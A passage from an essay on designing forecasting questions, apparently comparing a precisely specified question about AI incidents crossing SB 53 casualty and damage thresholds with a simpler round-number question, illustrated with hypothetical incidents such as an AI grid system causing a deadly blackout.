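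The other incident is close to the threshold. In June 2030, an AI system that balances a regional power grid wrongly cuts the supply during a heat wave. The health department first reports 19 deaths and 28 to 40 hospital admissions, or 47 to 59 casualties in total. The midpoint is 53, but the lowest estimate isn't above 50, so the administrators wait. Ten months after the incident, the department removes some unrelated cases. The new range is 43 to 53, with a midpoint of 48, so the incident doesn't meet A.

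The state also estimates the cost at $1.3 billion, of which $850 million is ruined equipment and spoiled goods and $450 million is lost business income. Only the $850 million counts toward B, so the incident doesn't meet it either, and all four answers remain no unless something else happens. If, after 14 months, a coroner attributed four more deaths at home to the blackout, the midpoint would rise to 52, but the deadline for revisions would have passed. The specimen would then give the wrong answer about the true toll, but forecasters would get their scores by a definite date.

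### Comparison with a round-number question

A plain alternative would be "Will AI cause an incident with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before January 1, 2032?" The chemical release clearly resolves it to yes. The blackout does so only if lost income counts as damage, which the wording leaves unclear. The writer might clarify this later, as the creator of the Manifold market on 1,000 deaths by 2035 did about self-driving cars, but early forecasters would have answered without the clarification.

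The plain question's advantage is that people can understand it from the title. A comment on *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that the more a writer tries to specify the criteria, the more likely there is to be a serious mismatch between the headline and the rules that decide the answer. Someone who reads only the specimen's title could easily assume that $1.3 billion in losses from a blackout would be enough. The specimen also takes more work to answer, so it may attract fewer forecasters. A precise question with nine forecasters could well be less informative than a vague one with 140.

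If forecasters put the plain question at 10 percent, a reader knows roughly how likely they think a very serious AI incident is. The reader can also follow that number from year to year if the group and its reading of the question stay much the same, but can't tell how likely an incident is to exceed SB 53's figures, or whether the forecasters have deaths or money in mind.

If the specimen's forecasts are 6 percent for A, 9 percent for B, 12 percent for C and 3 percent for D, an official can use the 12 percent as the chance of harm above the law's figures. Half of that probability comes from cases that meet only the damage test, so a health department would plan for a risk of 6 percent rather than 12. The 3 percent for D also suggests that about half the probability of a mass-casualty incident comes from incidents with fewer than 100 deaths, the older threshold. The plain question would count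 those incidents only if the damage reached $1 billion.
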